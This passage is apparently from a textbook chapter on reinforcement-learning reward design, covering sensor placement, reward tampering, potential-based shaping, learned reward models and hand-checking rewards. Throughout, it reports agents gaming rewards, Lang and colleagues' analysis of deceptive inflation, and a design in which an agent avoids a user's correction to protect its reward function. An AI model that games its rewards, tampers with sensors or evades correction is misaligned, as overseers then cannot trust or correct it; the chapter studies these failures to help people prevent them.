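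A sensor can point at the right thing and still give the same reading for success and failure. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2017 experiment in which researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by having people compare pairs of short video clips and choose the better one. The people saw the scene from only one viewpoint, and the robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, where it appeared to be holding the object but wasn't touching it.

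The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. They didn't have to change what they asked for, because the people judging the clips already wanted a real grasp but couldn't recognise one. A second camera at the side would presumably have worked too, unless the robot found a position that looked right from both angles.

A measurement can be too fine for its purpose. Whidden, a programmer who trained an agent to play the video game *Pokémon Red*, wanted it to explore. At each step, the program compared a shrunken copy of the screen with the copies it had already stored. If none was similar enough, the program rewarded the agent and stored the new copy. This got the agent out of its starting room, but it then settled in a part of the first town that had animated water, flowers and people walking about. The moving parts kept combining into new pictures, so the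 agent could collect rewards more easily by staying there than by walking to the next town.

Whidden raised the amount by which a screen had to differ before it counted as new, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. If the threshold were too high, a new street would count as one the agent had already seen. Dharna and colleagues point out that the trap required the combination of a reward for novelty, random animations and an agent that observed raw pixels. An agent told only that there were flowers would have avoided this trap, but it might have found another source of endless novelty in the more abstract descriptions.

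**Altered observations.** In another of Leike and colleagues' environments, an agent has to water tomato plants by walking over them. Each watered plant has a 3 percent chance of drying out at each step. The reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered, while a hidden performance function counts the tomatoes that are actually watered. A bucket sits in one corner. If the agent puts it over its head, every tomato looks watered, so the agent gets the maximum reward for standing still while the plants dry out.

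*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned these environments into text and ran four language models in them without training them on the task. Each score in the table is an average over 100 episodes. The highest possible scores are roughly 55 for tomatoes that look watered and 15 for tomatoes that are actually watered.

| Model | Tomatoes that look watered | Tomatoes that are watered |
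|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

The four models rank in opposite orders in the two columns, so anyone who had only the first column would choose the worst gardener.

It is less clear that the models were exploiting the bucket. A gap between two scores shows that a sensor is missing something, but not that the agent has learned to take advantage of it. The prompts did not mention tomatoes or watering, and a model that wandered into the bucket by accident would also have a gap. Similarly, in the supervisor environment, an agent that ignored the supervisor and crossed the forbidden square once in every episode would escape punishment half the time and have a gap of about 15 points. GPT-5-mini's gap there was 14.7, and Çağatan and Zhao report that all four models took the short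 cut whether or not the supervisor was present.

They also trained smaller models, of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on some of the other environments. Training on the visible reward raised that reward but didn't improve the hidden score, and sometimes made it worse.

### Judges who see only part of what happens

The people who watched the claw were also reward sensors, and they could not see behind it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what to expect from training when judges see only part of what an agent does. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of an agent's attempts and software learns a reward function from their choices.

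Lang and colleagues model a judge who observes part of each attempt, forms a belief about the rest, and estimates how good the whole attempt was. The judge is more likely to choose the attempt with the higher estimate, especially when the difference is large. The standard method treats these choices as if the judge had seen everything. Even with unlimited data, it therefore learns how good an attempt looks to the judge, which can differ from how good it is.

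If an attempt looks better than it is, the difference is its overestimation error, and if it looks worse, the difference is its underestimation error. Lang and colleagues define two kinds of bad behaviour by comparing a policy with a reference policy:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher average overestimation error and looks better on average.
- Overjustification: the policy has a lower average underestimation error but is worse on average.

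A doctoral student shows overjustification by spending an entire weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail, which leaves the supervisor very well informed but with no time to discuss what to do next. The claw seems to be a case of deceptive inflation. The definition concerns only errors and returns, so a policy can satisfy it without the agent intending to deceive.

Lang and colleagues proved that at least one of these must occur when a policy that looks best replaces one that is best, provided that neither policy is both. They assume that the state completely determines what the judge observes. The reason is fairly simple. Let A be a policy's average apparent return, T its average true return, O its average overestimation error and U its average underestimation error. Then

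A − T = O − U.

When the policy that looks best replaces the one that is best, A goes up and T goes down, so O − U must go up. This means that O has risen, U has fallen, or both. A rise in O together with the rise in A is deceptive inflation, and a fall in U together with the fall in T is overjustification.

Which one occurs depends on how suspicious the judges are. In one of their examples, an agent installs software and the judge reads only a log. The agent can suppress error messages, so a log that doesn't mention a package may mean that the agent never tried to install it or that it hid a failure. If judges seldom suspect a hidden failure, hiding errors increases the agent's reward. In another, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so judges who are too suspicious of a missing message will teach the agent to print long logs that the judges don't want to read. Telling judges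 to be more sceptical could therefore replace one problem with the other.

A possible remedy is to give the learning method information about what the judges can see and how they interpret it. Lang and colleagues tried this on the two examples with simulated judges, using four combinations of settings. The standard method never learned the best policy. The adjusted method learned it in three cases, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons can show how much the judges would mind the suppression.

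The remedy also requires a model of what each judge believes. Lang and colleagues proved that a small mistake in this model leads to only a small mistake in the learned return, provided the comparisons would determine the return if the model were correct. But people don't form precise beliefs about everything that could be happening inside a computer, so even an approximate model may be hard to build. Showing the judges more, perhaps for only some attempts, looks easier.

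### When the reading itself may be wrong

If a robot gets a perfect score in the shower, people may want robots to be clean, or the robot's sensor may have short-circuited. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) use this example in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* to ask what an agent can learn when the reward it observes may differ from the true one. They call any such difference corruption, whether it comes from a faulty sensor, a bug or a badly chosen reward, so the boat in the lagoon is also an example of corruption.

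Without further assumptions, the agent can learn nothing useful. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1. For every possible world there is a mirror world where a state with true reward r has true reward 1 - r instead, but corruption makes the observed rewards the same. The agent therefore behaves identically in both. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so anything it gains in one it loses in the other. For example, if it leaves the shower to bake cakes, it may be in the world where the observed reward for cakes is corrupt.

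The proof uses regret, the amount by which an agent's true reward falls short of what it could have earned if it had known the truth. Every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

Everitt and colleagues then made the problem easier by assuming that only a few states are corrupt, that most states are fairly good, and that the agent can go anywhere and stay there. They still found environments in which an ordinary agent has an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1. Even an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence of the true reward, which it tries to maximise, can do just as badly. If it has no evidence about which states are corrupt, it will settle on the state with the most promising reading, which may be corrupt.

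An ordinary agent learns about the reward for being in the shower only when it is there, where its sensor may be wet. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which lets an agent in one place learn about the value of being in another. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask someone whether it should be in the shower.

In their two-state example, each state's true reward is either 0 or 1, and at most one of the states corrupts readings. An ordinary agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. It can't tell whether the true rewards are 0 and 1, 0 and 0 (if the second state is corrupt), or 1 and 1 (if the first is). With decoupled feedback, the agent gets a report on both states from each of them. If both reports give 0 and 1, those must be the true rewards, because otherwise both states would be corrupt.

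If two reports disagree, the agent needs a third, so that the two accurate ones outnumber the corrupt one. In general, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved that when up to q states may be corrupt, an agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can get reports on each state either from a state known to be safe, such as the laboratory, or from more than 2q states.

This result assumes that corruption comes from the place where the agent receives the report, not from the thing the report is about, because more reports help only if they can be wrong independently. Water in the sensor fits that assumption. A person who wrongly believes that robots like showers does not, because that person would give the robot the same wrong answer in every room of the house.

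### Tampering

So far the agent has mostly exploited existing gaps. The vacuum's bumper, for example, still works while the robot reverses. Tampering means gaining reward by altering the sensor, its reading or the reward code instead of the thing being measured. A self-driving car would be tampering if it used a bug to make its GPS receiver report that it had arrived.

The boundary is sometimes unclear, because a robot changes what its camera shows whenever it turns its head, as its designers expect. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) therefore counts a change as tampering only if the agent pushes the relationship between the world and the sensor reading outside the range the designers intended, for example by sticking a photograph of a clean office over the lens.

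Diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects can be used to analyse the incentive to tamper. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. Such a chain makes an incentive possible but not certain. The remedies for tampering work by removing these chains.

#### Changing the reward function

In one example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. It should collect diamonds in a goal area, but its reward function initially rewards rocks instead. A user on the grid will correct the function if the agent passes by. Two other squares let the agent change the values of rocks and diamonds itself. An ordinary agent that maximises its total reward will make both valuable and collect everything.

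One remedy is to have the agent judge all its plans by its current reward function. The agent then gains nothing by making diamonds valuable tomorrow, because the current function does not reward them. But if it foresees that a different reward function would change its later behaviour, it has a reason to protect the current one. In the example, it avoids the user and collects rocks. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as if it would always keep its current reward function. This agent neither seeks nor avoids changes to the function, so it walks past the user, receives the correction and collects diamonds.

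The second agent is better if the users might need to correct the reward, and the first is better if the main danger is accidental damage to it. The second agent has no incentive to tamper only if its reward depends solely on the state of the world and its reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. The second condition could fail if, for instance, other people or machines could inspect the function, because the agent might then change it to persuade them that it would cooperate.

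Another remedy is to have the agent treat corrections as evidence about what the user wants. False evidence would not change what the user wants, so the agent's only incentive is to make the evidence more informative. In the example, it goes straight to the user to find out. But an agent with a strong incentive to learn what people want might interrogate them forcefully. The designers also have to specify in advance how the user's behaviour relates to the user's wishes, and the agent can't check this against data because it never observes the true reward. If the designers specify the relationship wrongly, the agent may ignore a correction that it should have accepted.

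To avoid that specification, the agent could work out which reward function it would have ended up with if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there. It would then maximise that function. This requires a good causal model of how users make corrections. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) develops a related idea, in which an agent chooses an action by planning in a deliberately altered model of the world, then performs it in the real world. Holtman uses this to suppress the agent's incentive to manipulate a terminal through which people improve its reward function.

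#### Changing what the reward function receives

These remedies protect the reward function but not its inputs. In a second version of the grid, the agent has a camera that covers four squares, and it can stick pictures of diamonds on the lens. Its reward is the number of diamonds that the camera shows in the goal area. The agent earns the most by covering the lens with fake diamonds and going to the goal area.

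A reward function that uses the agent's whole history could give no reward for this, because that history includes the agent's visits to the squares that supply the pictures. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues show that a suitable function exists whenever some fixed way of acting reliably does the task. The function in their proof rewards the agent only for acting in exactly that way, which would be useless in practice because the designers could program the behaviour directly.

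A more promising idea, from earlier work by Bill Hibbard, is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. An agent that remembers sticking four pictures on its lens, and needs to predict what it will see when they come off, has reason to keep track of where the real diamonds are. But the reward function has to interpret these beliefs correctly, and some observations must eventually reveal how the task is going. The agent must also have no incentive to alter its own predictions, which requires the same kind of design as before.

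If an agent uses the same camera for its policy and its reward, covering the lens also stops it from seeing where it is going. If the reward has a separate camera, the agent can cover that one and still see. Giving the reward its own sensors therefore strengthens the incentive to tamper with them, even if it makes them harder to reach.

These results concern ideal agents in worlds where the assumptions hold. Everitt and colleagues leave it to later work to turn the designs into practical algorithms and test them. The designs also don't correct a reward that was wrong in the first place, so a vacuum that could never tamper with its bumper would still reverse into the furniture.

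### What good placement costs

Measuring outcomes leaves the agent fewer ways to earn reward without doing the task. In an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a designer notices that a cleaning robot normally uses more bleach when it cleans more, and so rewards it for using bleach. The robot can then earn reward by pouring bleach down the drain. Measuring how clean the floor is would avoid this, but it requires a better sensor and often a longer wait.

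Sometimes the desired outcome is too rare to train on. In the dungeon game *NetHack*, the player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a maze and bring it back to the surface. Software can easily detect this, but, as Dharna and colleagues explain, it happens so rarely that rewarding it alone gives an agent nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore usually train agents on the game's score. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over.

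Keeping sensors out of the agent's reach makes tampering harder. The vibration sensors on the furniture are harder to tamper with than a bumper, which the robot can jam. But the designers have to install and maintain them, which they can do only in a test flat. A policy trained there may never learn to avoid a sleeping cat, because the cat has no sensor on it. To be out of reach, a camera also needs a line of sight that the agent can't block. Whether a software grader is out of reach depends mostly on what the agent has permission to change.

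Moving the sensors away from the agent gives only limited protection, because something physical always has to compute the reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to work indefinitely as agents become more capable. This is hardly a worry for a vacuum cleaner, and putting a camera on the ceiling is probably more worthwhile than redesigning the learning algorithm.

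Independent readings make it less likely that one fault will decide the reward, but the designers must choose how to combine them. For example, they could install three collision sensors with unrelated errors, each of which misses 10 percent of collisions and gives a false alarm on 1 percent of steps.

| Rule for counting a collision | Collisions missed | False alarms in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
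| The only sensor reports it | 10% | 1 |
| Any of three sensors reports it | 0.1% | 3 |
| At least two of three sensors report it | 2.8% | 0.03 |

If the penalty is 10 points per collision and every report counts as one, a robot that never collides still loses about 30 points per episode to false alarms. This doesn't change the ranking of policies if false alarms are equally likely whatever the robot does. But if they come from vibration at high speed, the robot will learn to drive very slowly.

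Requiring two reports looks like a good compromise in the table only because the errors there are unrelated. Three cameras would all miss a collision in the same dark corner, and the agent would tend to find that corner during training. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* makes the same objection to combining several rewards, since some bad behaviours may affect all of them at once. A bumper, a camera and a vibration sensor are less likely to miss the same collision, so they are a better choice than three cameras even if each is slightly less accurate.

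If the designers put all their good sensors into the reward, they also have none left for the separate measure of true return.

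## Turning measurements into a reward

Once the sensors are in place, the designers have to decide which readings earn reward and how much. The simplest rule is to reward only success. For example, the vacuum could get 1 point at the end of a run if it has covered the whole floor without a collision, and 0 otherwise. Researchers call such a reward sparse because most steps earn nothing, as do most episodes early in training. A dense reward, such as the one for speed, gives the agent some information at nearly every step.

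### Success or progress

An agent can learn from a sparse reward only after it has succeeded by chance. Suppose success takes 20 correct choices in a row, each from four options. An agent that chooses at random will succeed about once in 4²⁰ episodes, or roughly once in a trillion. If the designers add a reward for getting the first ten choices right, the agent will earn it about once in a million episodes. Once it has learned those ten, it needs about another million episodes to find the rest.

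The reward for getting halfway is a proxy, since nobody wants the agent to get halfway for its own sake. It does little harm if the agent can earn it only once, but more if the agent can go back and earn it again.

Dharna and colleagues describe a case from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in the video game *StarCraft II* in which a separate agent controls each unit. The designers rewarded the agents for damaging enemy units, which is normally how an army wins. But some enemy units have shields that recharge, so the agents learned to leave those units alive, wait for the shields to recover and shoot again.

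### NetHack's score

Winning *NetHack*, which players call ascension, is too rare to train on, so the game's score is usually used instead. The 2021 NetHack Challenge ranked programs by their number of wins, with the median score as the first tie-breaker (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022, *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*). No program won, so the median score decided the ranking.

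The organisers had some reason to trust the score. A player can win with as few as 12,200 points, but in a sample of 20,000 winning games by people the average was 6.98 million. Winners therefore tend to have high scores, but it doesn't follow that a weak player who raises its score has come closer to winning. All the programs were weak players, and the best had a median score of 5,300, only a little better than a beginner's.

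Several programs did well by keeping weak characters, such as healers and tourists, on the first level. Each program had to play a rotating set of characters, and the weak ones are in great danger on the lower levels. Staying on the first level protected them and so helped the median score, but it probably also starved many of them, because a character that doesn't explore soon runs out of food. Other programs stopped playing once they had reached a certain score, to save time in the evaluation. The best entry that used a neural network quit in 46 percent of its games.

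Dharna and colleagues say that the agents learned to camp on the early levels, but in some cases the programmers probably made that choice, since Hambro and colleagues describe the restriction as intentional. The top three programs overall followed hand-written rules and did not use a neural network. The best neural entry, which was among those that kept to the first level, had learned only how to fight, and hand-written rules controlled its exploration. So the competition is good evidence that the score is a poor stand-in for progress, but weaker evidence about how reinforcement learning responds to it, because programmers who want to win a prize can exploit a score too.

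The organisers suggested that a future competition might reward particular achievements along the way. Researchers now have a measure of progress that uses the dungeon level and experience level a player has reached to estimate its chance of eventually winning. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) trains agents on the score and uses this estimate as its main measure of their performance. That seems better than using the estimate as the reward. Reaching a deep level is a good sign in a player who prepared for it, but an agent rewarded for the estimate might simply run down the stairs.

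On 21 September 2026, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra won a game of *NetHack* after 37,140 turns. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, believes this is the first recorded win by a language-model agent. The model won on its third attempt, playing through software it had written. Whether a reward is too sparse therefore depends on the agent. An agent that wins one game in three could learn from wins alone, although training would be expensive because each game takes tens of thousands of turns.

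A reward for success also needs a way to detect success. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment by Klissarov and colleagues, who trained agents to find *NetHack*'s Oracle, a character who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. The software recorded success in an unprecedented 40 percent of games, but the researchers found that their agent spent all its time on the first level, hunting for a yellow mold. Eating the mold made the agent's character hallucinate, so every monster looked like a different monster at each step. Often, a monster next to the character eventually looked like the Oracle. The software recorded this as a success because it checked only whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the character.

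### The bicycle

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Suppose an agent riding a bicycle gets 1 point for every metre it moves closer to a goal 1,000 metres away, and loses no points for moving away. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points. If the agent rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, it gets about 60 metres closer during half of each lap and moves the same distance away during the other half, so each lap earns about 60 points. After 17 laps, it has earned more than it would by reaching the goal. A bicycle is also very stable on a circle of the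 right size, which must have helped an agent that was still learning to balance.

The natural fix is to deduct as many points for riding away as the agent gets for riding closer. The agent then gains 60 points and loses 60 on each lap.

### Shaping that keeps the ranking of policies

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a theorem. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which could be higher for states closer to the goal. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward

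F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the same discount factor as in the return. The theorem holds that, under a condition on how episodes end, adding F to any reward function leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

Klassen's lecture on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), gives an example with four squares in a row and a goal beyond the last one. The agent loses 1 point for each step between squares and earns 100 for entering the goal, with no discounting. The designer could try to speed up learning by adding 3 points for every step in the right direction, or by giving the squares potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and the goal a potential of 9.

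| | Original reward | Bonus of 3 for steps forward | Reward with potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step forward | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| One step back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| A step forward and a step back | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |

With the simple bonus, an agent gains a point each time it goes forward and back, so with unlimited time it need never finish. With potentials, it gains 3 points of shaping reward for the step forward and loses them on the way back, so it still loses 2 points per loop, as it did under the original reward.

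The proof consists mostly of adding up the extra rewards. Let Φ₀ be the potential of the starting state and Φ₁, Φ₂ and Φ₃ the potentials after one, two and three steps. The discounted shaping rewards for three steps add up to

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀.

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the sum for an episode of N steps:

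shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(first state).

The agent can't change the first state, so if the term for the last state is zero, shaping lowers the return of every policy from a given starting point by the same amount. The ranking of policies stays the same. As Klassen points out, a policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is therefore also nearly optimal without it.

Without the γ in the formula, an agent can gain reward by moving back and forth. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the designer leaves it out, so that the shaping reward is just the change in potential. The agent then gains 3 points by moving from the first square to the second and loses 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 after discounting by moving back one step later, for a net gain of 0.3. With the correct formula, it gains 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 by moving forward and loses 2.7 after discounting by moving back, so the net gain is zero.

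Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward without this form may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows something more about the environment. Other bonuses can still help. The bird that searched for worms did far better with a large bonus for doing things it hadn't done lately. But the designer has to check such a bonus in the environment where the agent will learn, whereas a potential is safe even if nobody knows how the environment works.

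A safe potential may still be useless. The ideal potential for each state would be the best policy's expected return from that state, since the agent would then lose shaped reward as soon as it made a mistake. Designers don't know this number in advance, but they can often guess it. In one of the experiments Klassen describes, an agent crosses a grid, losing 1 point per step. Each move goes in the intended direction with a probability of 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise, so the agent should progress by about 0.8 squares per step. From eight squares away from the goal, it needs about ten steps, so a reasonable potential there is −10.

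Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* gives another explanation of why the method is safe. Many learning algorithms estimate the return from each action in each state and correct the estimates with experience. Wiewiora proved that, for such an algorithm, adding potential-based rewards has the same effect on learning as using the potentials as the initial estimates. The potentials are therefore a first guess, which the agent can later correct. The method doesn't change which policy is optimal, but a bad guess can waste a lot of training time, and if training stops early the agent may not have recovered from it.

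### How episodes end

The condition on endings makes no difference in the row of squares, because every successful run ends at the same goal and gets the same 9 points for it. But Grześ gives an example with two possible endings where it does matter. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 0.9, and ignoring the potential of the state before, which is the same for both, the first ending is worth 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 with shaping, and the second is worth 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 109. The agent will choose the ending with no reward, as it will for any γ above about 0.1.

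The solution is to treat the potential as zero in any state that ends the episode. Omitting the shaping reward for the last step doesn't work, because the same problem can then arise one step earlier. In Klassen's example, if the goal has a potential of zero, the final step earns 100 − 9 = 91 points and going straight to the goal earns 97 in total, as in the original problem. The 9-point deduction can look like a punishment for reaching the goal, but a designer who removed it as a bug would also remove the guarantee.

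If a time limit stops every training run after 1,000 steps, the agent may be anywhere when the run ends, and a nonzero potential there will reward it for being in the right place when time runs out. Grześ's rule is to set the potential to zero in the state where a run stops. The same state can keep its usual potential when the agent passes through it in the middle of another run.

### A wrong reward stays wrong

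Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies under the original reward, whatever that reward is. Suppose the vacuum's designers keep their reward for speed and bumper presses and add a potential that rises with the area of floor covered. The shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, so careless reversing still scores 20 points more than careful driving. To make floor coverage affect the ranking, they have to put it in the original reward. Likewise, a potential for progress around the course would not have made OpenAI's boat leave its lagoon.

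*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an error of this kind. Researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego brick on top of a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside while the arm was not touching the brick. Picking up a brick and placing it accurately is difficult, so the agent turned the red brick upside down instead.

If the two bricks are equally tall, overturning the brick raises its underside about as high as stacking it on the blue one would. Even with a perfectly accurate sensor, the reward would barely distinguish the two results. Potential-based shaping would not help, because it would leave them nearly tied.

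Krakovna and colleagues suggest two more requirements. The top of the red brick should be above its underside, which rules out turning it over, and its underside should line up with the top of the blue brick, which rules out leaving it somewhere else. They warn that it is easy to miss one of these criteria. The reward's designers presumably pictured an upright brick, for which the height of the underside is a sensible thing to measure.

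Similar errors can affect rewards for intermediate steps. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that OpenAI trained to play *Minecraft*, where a player has to make simple tools before better ones. The agents got a reward when a new item appeared in their inventory. An agent could make an item appear without crafting it by clicking on it in the recipe book and closing the inventory at the right moment. The item was unusable, so an agent that earned the reward for a crafting table this way still couldn't use the table to make a pickaxe.

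An agent that had first learned to imitate the opening minutes of human games avoided this trap. The researchers thought it already knew enough about crafting to reach the later rewards, which the fake items could not help it earn. Rewards for later steps can therefore discourage an agent from exploiting a flaw in an earlier reward, but only if the agent gets far enough to collect them.

### Trial and error

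In practice, people seldom derive a reward from a theorem. Booth and colleagues surveyed researchers and practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). Of those who answered, 92 percent said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89 percent said their rewards were less than optimal and led to unintended behaviour. The respondents may not be typical, but they were describing their own work and had no obvious reason to make it sound worse than it was.

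Designers usually write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the reward's numbers. Booth and colleagues studied the consequences using the grid with food and water from Singh and colleagues' experiments. They found that a reward which works very well with one learning algorithm may work badly with another, or with the same algorithm at different settings. Designers can therefore overfit a reward to one algorithm and its settings. The bird's reward was fitted this closely on purpose, but with trial and error it happens by accident, and the designer may not find out until somebody changes the algorithm.

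Booth and colleagues also watched experts design rewards for the grid. The experts typically scored each situation by how good it was compared with the others, but the agent maximises the total over time. Suppose a designer gives 1 point for each step on which the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 if it is only hungry, and 0 if it is thirsty. An agent that goes back and forth between the food and the water might be fully satisfied on 20 percent of steps, only hungry on 40 percent and thirsty on the rest, for an average of 0.4. An agent that stays beside the water and never eats averages nearly 0.5, so starving is the best policy under this reward even though the numbers rank the situations correctly.

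Singh and colleagues avoided this because all their best rewards were negative whenever the agent was hungry. More generally, after assigning a number to each situation, a designer should add up the numbers over a few whole episodes, including one in which the agent finds a tolerable place and stays there.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

People can often tell whether one brick is on top of another without being able to define "on top of", which is the main argument for learning the reward from human judgments. People choose between pairs of attempts, software fits a reward model, usually a neural network, to their choices, and the agent trains on the model's output. The judges can be wrong, as they were about the robot hand that hovered between the camera and the object, but a reward model can also fail when every judgment is right.

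Fluri and colleagues (2024) analysed why in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. A reward model learns from a collection of attempts, and its builders measure its average error on attempts of the same sort. Training then pushes the agent towards whatever the model scores most highly, which may be behaviour that is rare in the collection.

Suppose the vacuum's designers collect 10,000 runs, only 10 of which involve careless reversing. People score the runs correctly, giving 70 for careful driving and 40 for reversing. The reward model learns every score correctly except for reversing, which it scores at 90. Its average error is only 10 × 50 ÷ 10,000 = 0.05 points, but an agent trained on the model will learn to reverse, and its true return will be 40 instead of 70.

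Fluri and colleagues proved that a sufficiently low average error guarantees a small loss, but the error may have to be very low. In the example, careful driving stays ahead if the model overestimates reversing by less than 30 points, so an average error below 0.03 would be enough. If reversing appeared in only one run in a million, the average error would have to be below 0.00003. For any fixed error above zero, there are realistic datasets on which a model can achieve that error and still lead to a very bad policy. Fluri and colleagues found similar problems when training penalises the agent for departing from a reference policy, a common precaution against over-optimising reward models.

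It helps to keep collecting judgments while the agent trains, as the researchers did with the robot hand. When the vacuum starts to reverse, its new runs will include a lot of reversing, and people can mark those runs down. Krakovna and colleagues also recommend additional feedback to correct an agent that exploits a model's errors. This works only for errors that the judges can see, and people have to keep judging as long as training keeps producing new behaviour.

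Comparisons also leave some of the reward undetermined. If two complete runs begin in the same state, potential-based shaping with the right condition on endings changes both returns by the same amount, so people's choices between them fit the shaped and unshaped rewards equally well. The two rewards also rank policies in the same way, so it doesn't matter which one the model learns. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out all the changes to a reward that leave the optimal policies unchanged. Where the remaining ambiguity does matter, combining sources of information, such as comparisons and demonstrations, can sometimes help.

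### Rewards written by language models

*Eureka* (Ma et al., 2023) used a language model to automate the trial and error of designing rewards. GPT-4 read a task description and the code of the simulated environment, then wrote a batch of reward functions as short programs. The system trained an agent on each one, picked the best, and gave GPT-4 a summary of that agent's training so that it could write an improved batch. The resulting rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83 percent of 29 tasks, most of which involved simulated robots.

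Some of these rewards produced better behaviour than the experts' versions despite having little in common with them. The best reward for training an agent need not resemble the designer's objective, so people can't judge such a reward by whether it looks familiar.

Eureka can try so many rewards because each task comes with a measure of success, which the system uses to choose among them. People still have to write that measure, and any flaw in it will influence which reward Eureka chooses. A system that used the Oracle's symbol to measure success could easily have chosen a reward that sent agents to look for yellow mold. Eureka's rewards may also suit the particular algorithm it tested them on, for the same reason that people's do.

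When trials are too expensive or dangerous, as with insulin doses for real patients, a language model has to get the reward right without seeing any results. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments, even a very detailed description often didn't help. It therefore seems sensible to have a person set the weights, since a model may have very little information about how much risk a particular clinic will accept, even if it has a great deal about insulin.

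Researchers can also use a language model to assess progress directly. Klissarov and colleagues, whose agent hallucinated the Oracle, trained a reward model on a language model's assessments of what looks like progress in *NetHack*, then used the reward model's output to train the agent. According to Dharna and colleagues, agents trained by earlier methods had not discovered the trick with the mold. The researchers suspected that the new reward had made their agent explore better and so reach rarer parts of the game. If so, the language model helped the agent explore, and this exposed a flaw that was already in the success check.

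One advantage of a reward that a language model has written as code over a neural reward model is that people can read it. They can look for a bonus that the agent could collect repeatedly, or a time limit that rewards it for stopping in the right place. They can also calculate the reward for a few imagined episodes by hand before training.

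## Checking what a reward favours before training

Designers can catch many flaws in a reward before training by working out which behaviours it favours. The simplest of these checks can be done with pencil and paper. Training an agent to find the flaws takes a lot of computation, and the result can mislead. The agent may behave badly because the learning algorithm failed, even though the reward is good, or it may behave well because the reward's flaw happens not to matter in the training environment.

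### Scoring imagined behaviours

The designer lists a few things the agent might do, calculates the return of each, and checks whether the ranking fits the agent's purpose. The list should include doing the job well, doing nothing and cheating. For the vacuum, careful driving earns 70, staying in the dock earns 0 and circling on an empty patch of carpet earns 100. These three returns are enough to show that the reward needs more work.

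Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, checked published rewards for self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 papers and studied ten of them closely, often writing to the researchers for details that the papers left out. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the returns for two imagined cars, one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the car to stay parked, but seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where crashes matter less.

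Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka's reward for driving through a roundabout, for example, gives points for speed and subtracts 0.1 at every step, 10 for a collision and 1 for leaving the lane. Knox and colleagues estimate that a complete trip scores 1,225, crashing halfway scores 601.5 and staying parked until time runs out scores −50. Even an immediate crash would score about −11, which is better than staying parked, because the collision ends the episode and so stops the penalty at each step. A designer who combines a time penalty with early endings should check what the agent gains by failing quickly.

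Hand scoring can also expose problems in reward terms that look harmless. Suppose a car earns reward in proportion to how much of its route it completes. A taxi service that always drops passengers halfway then has the same expected return as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second.

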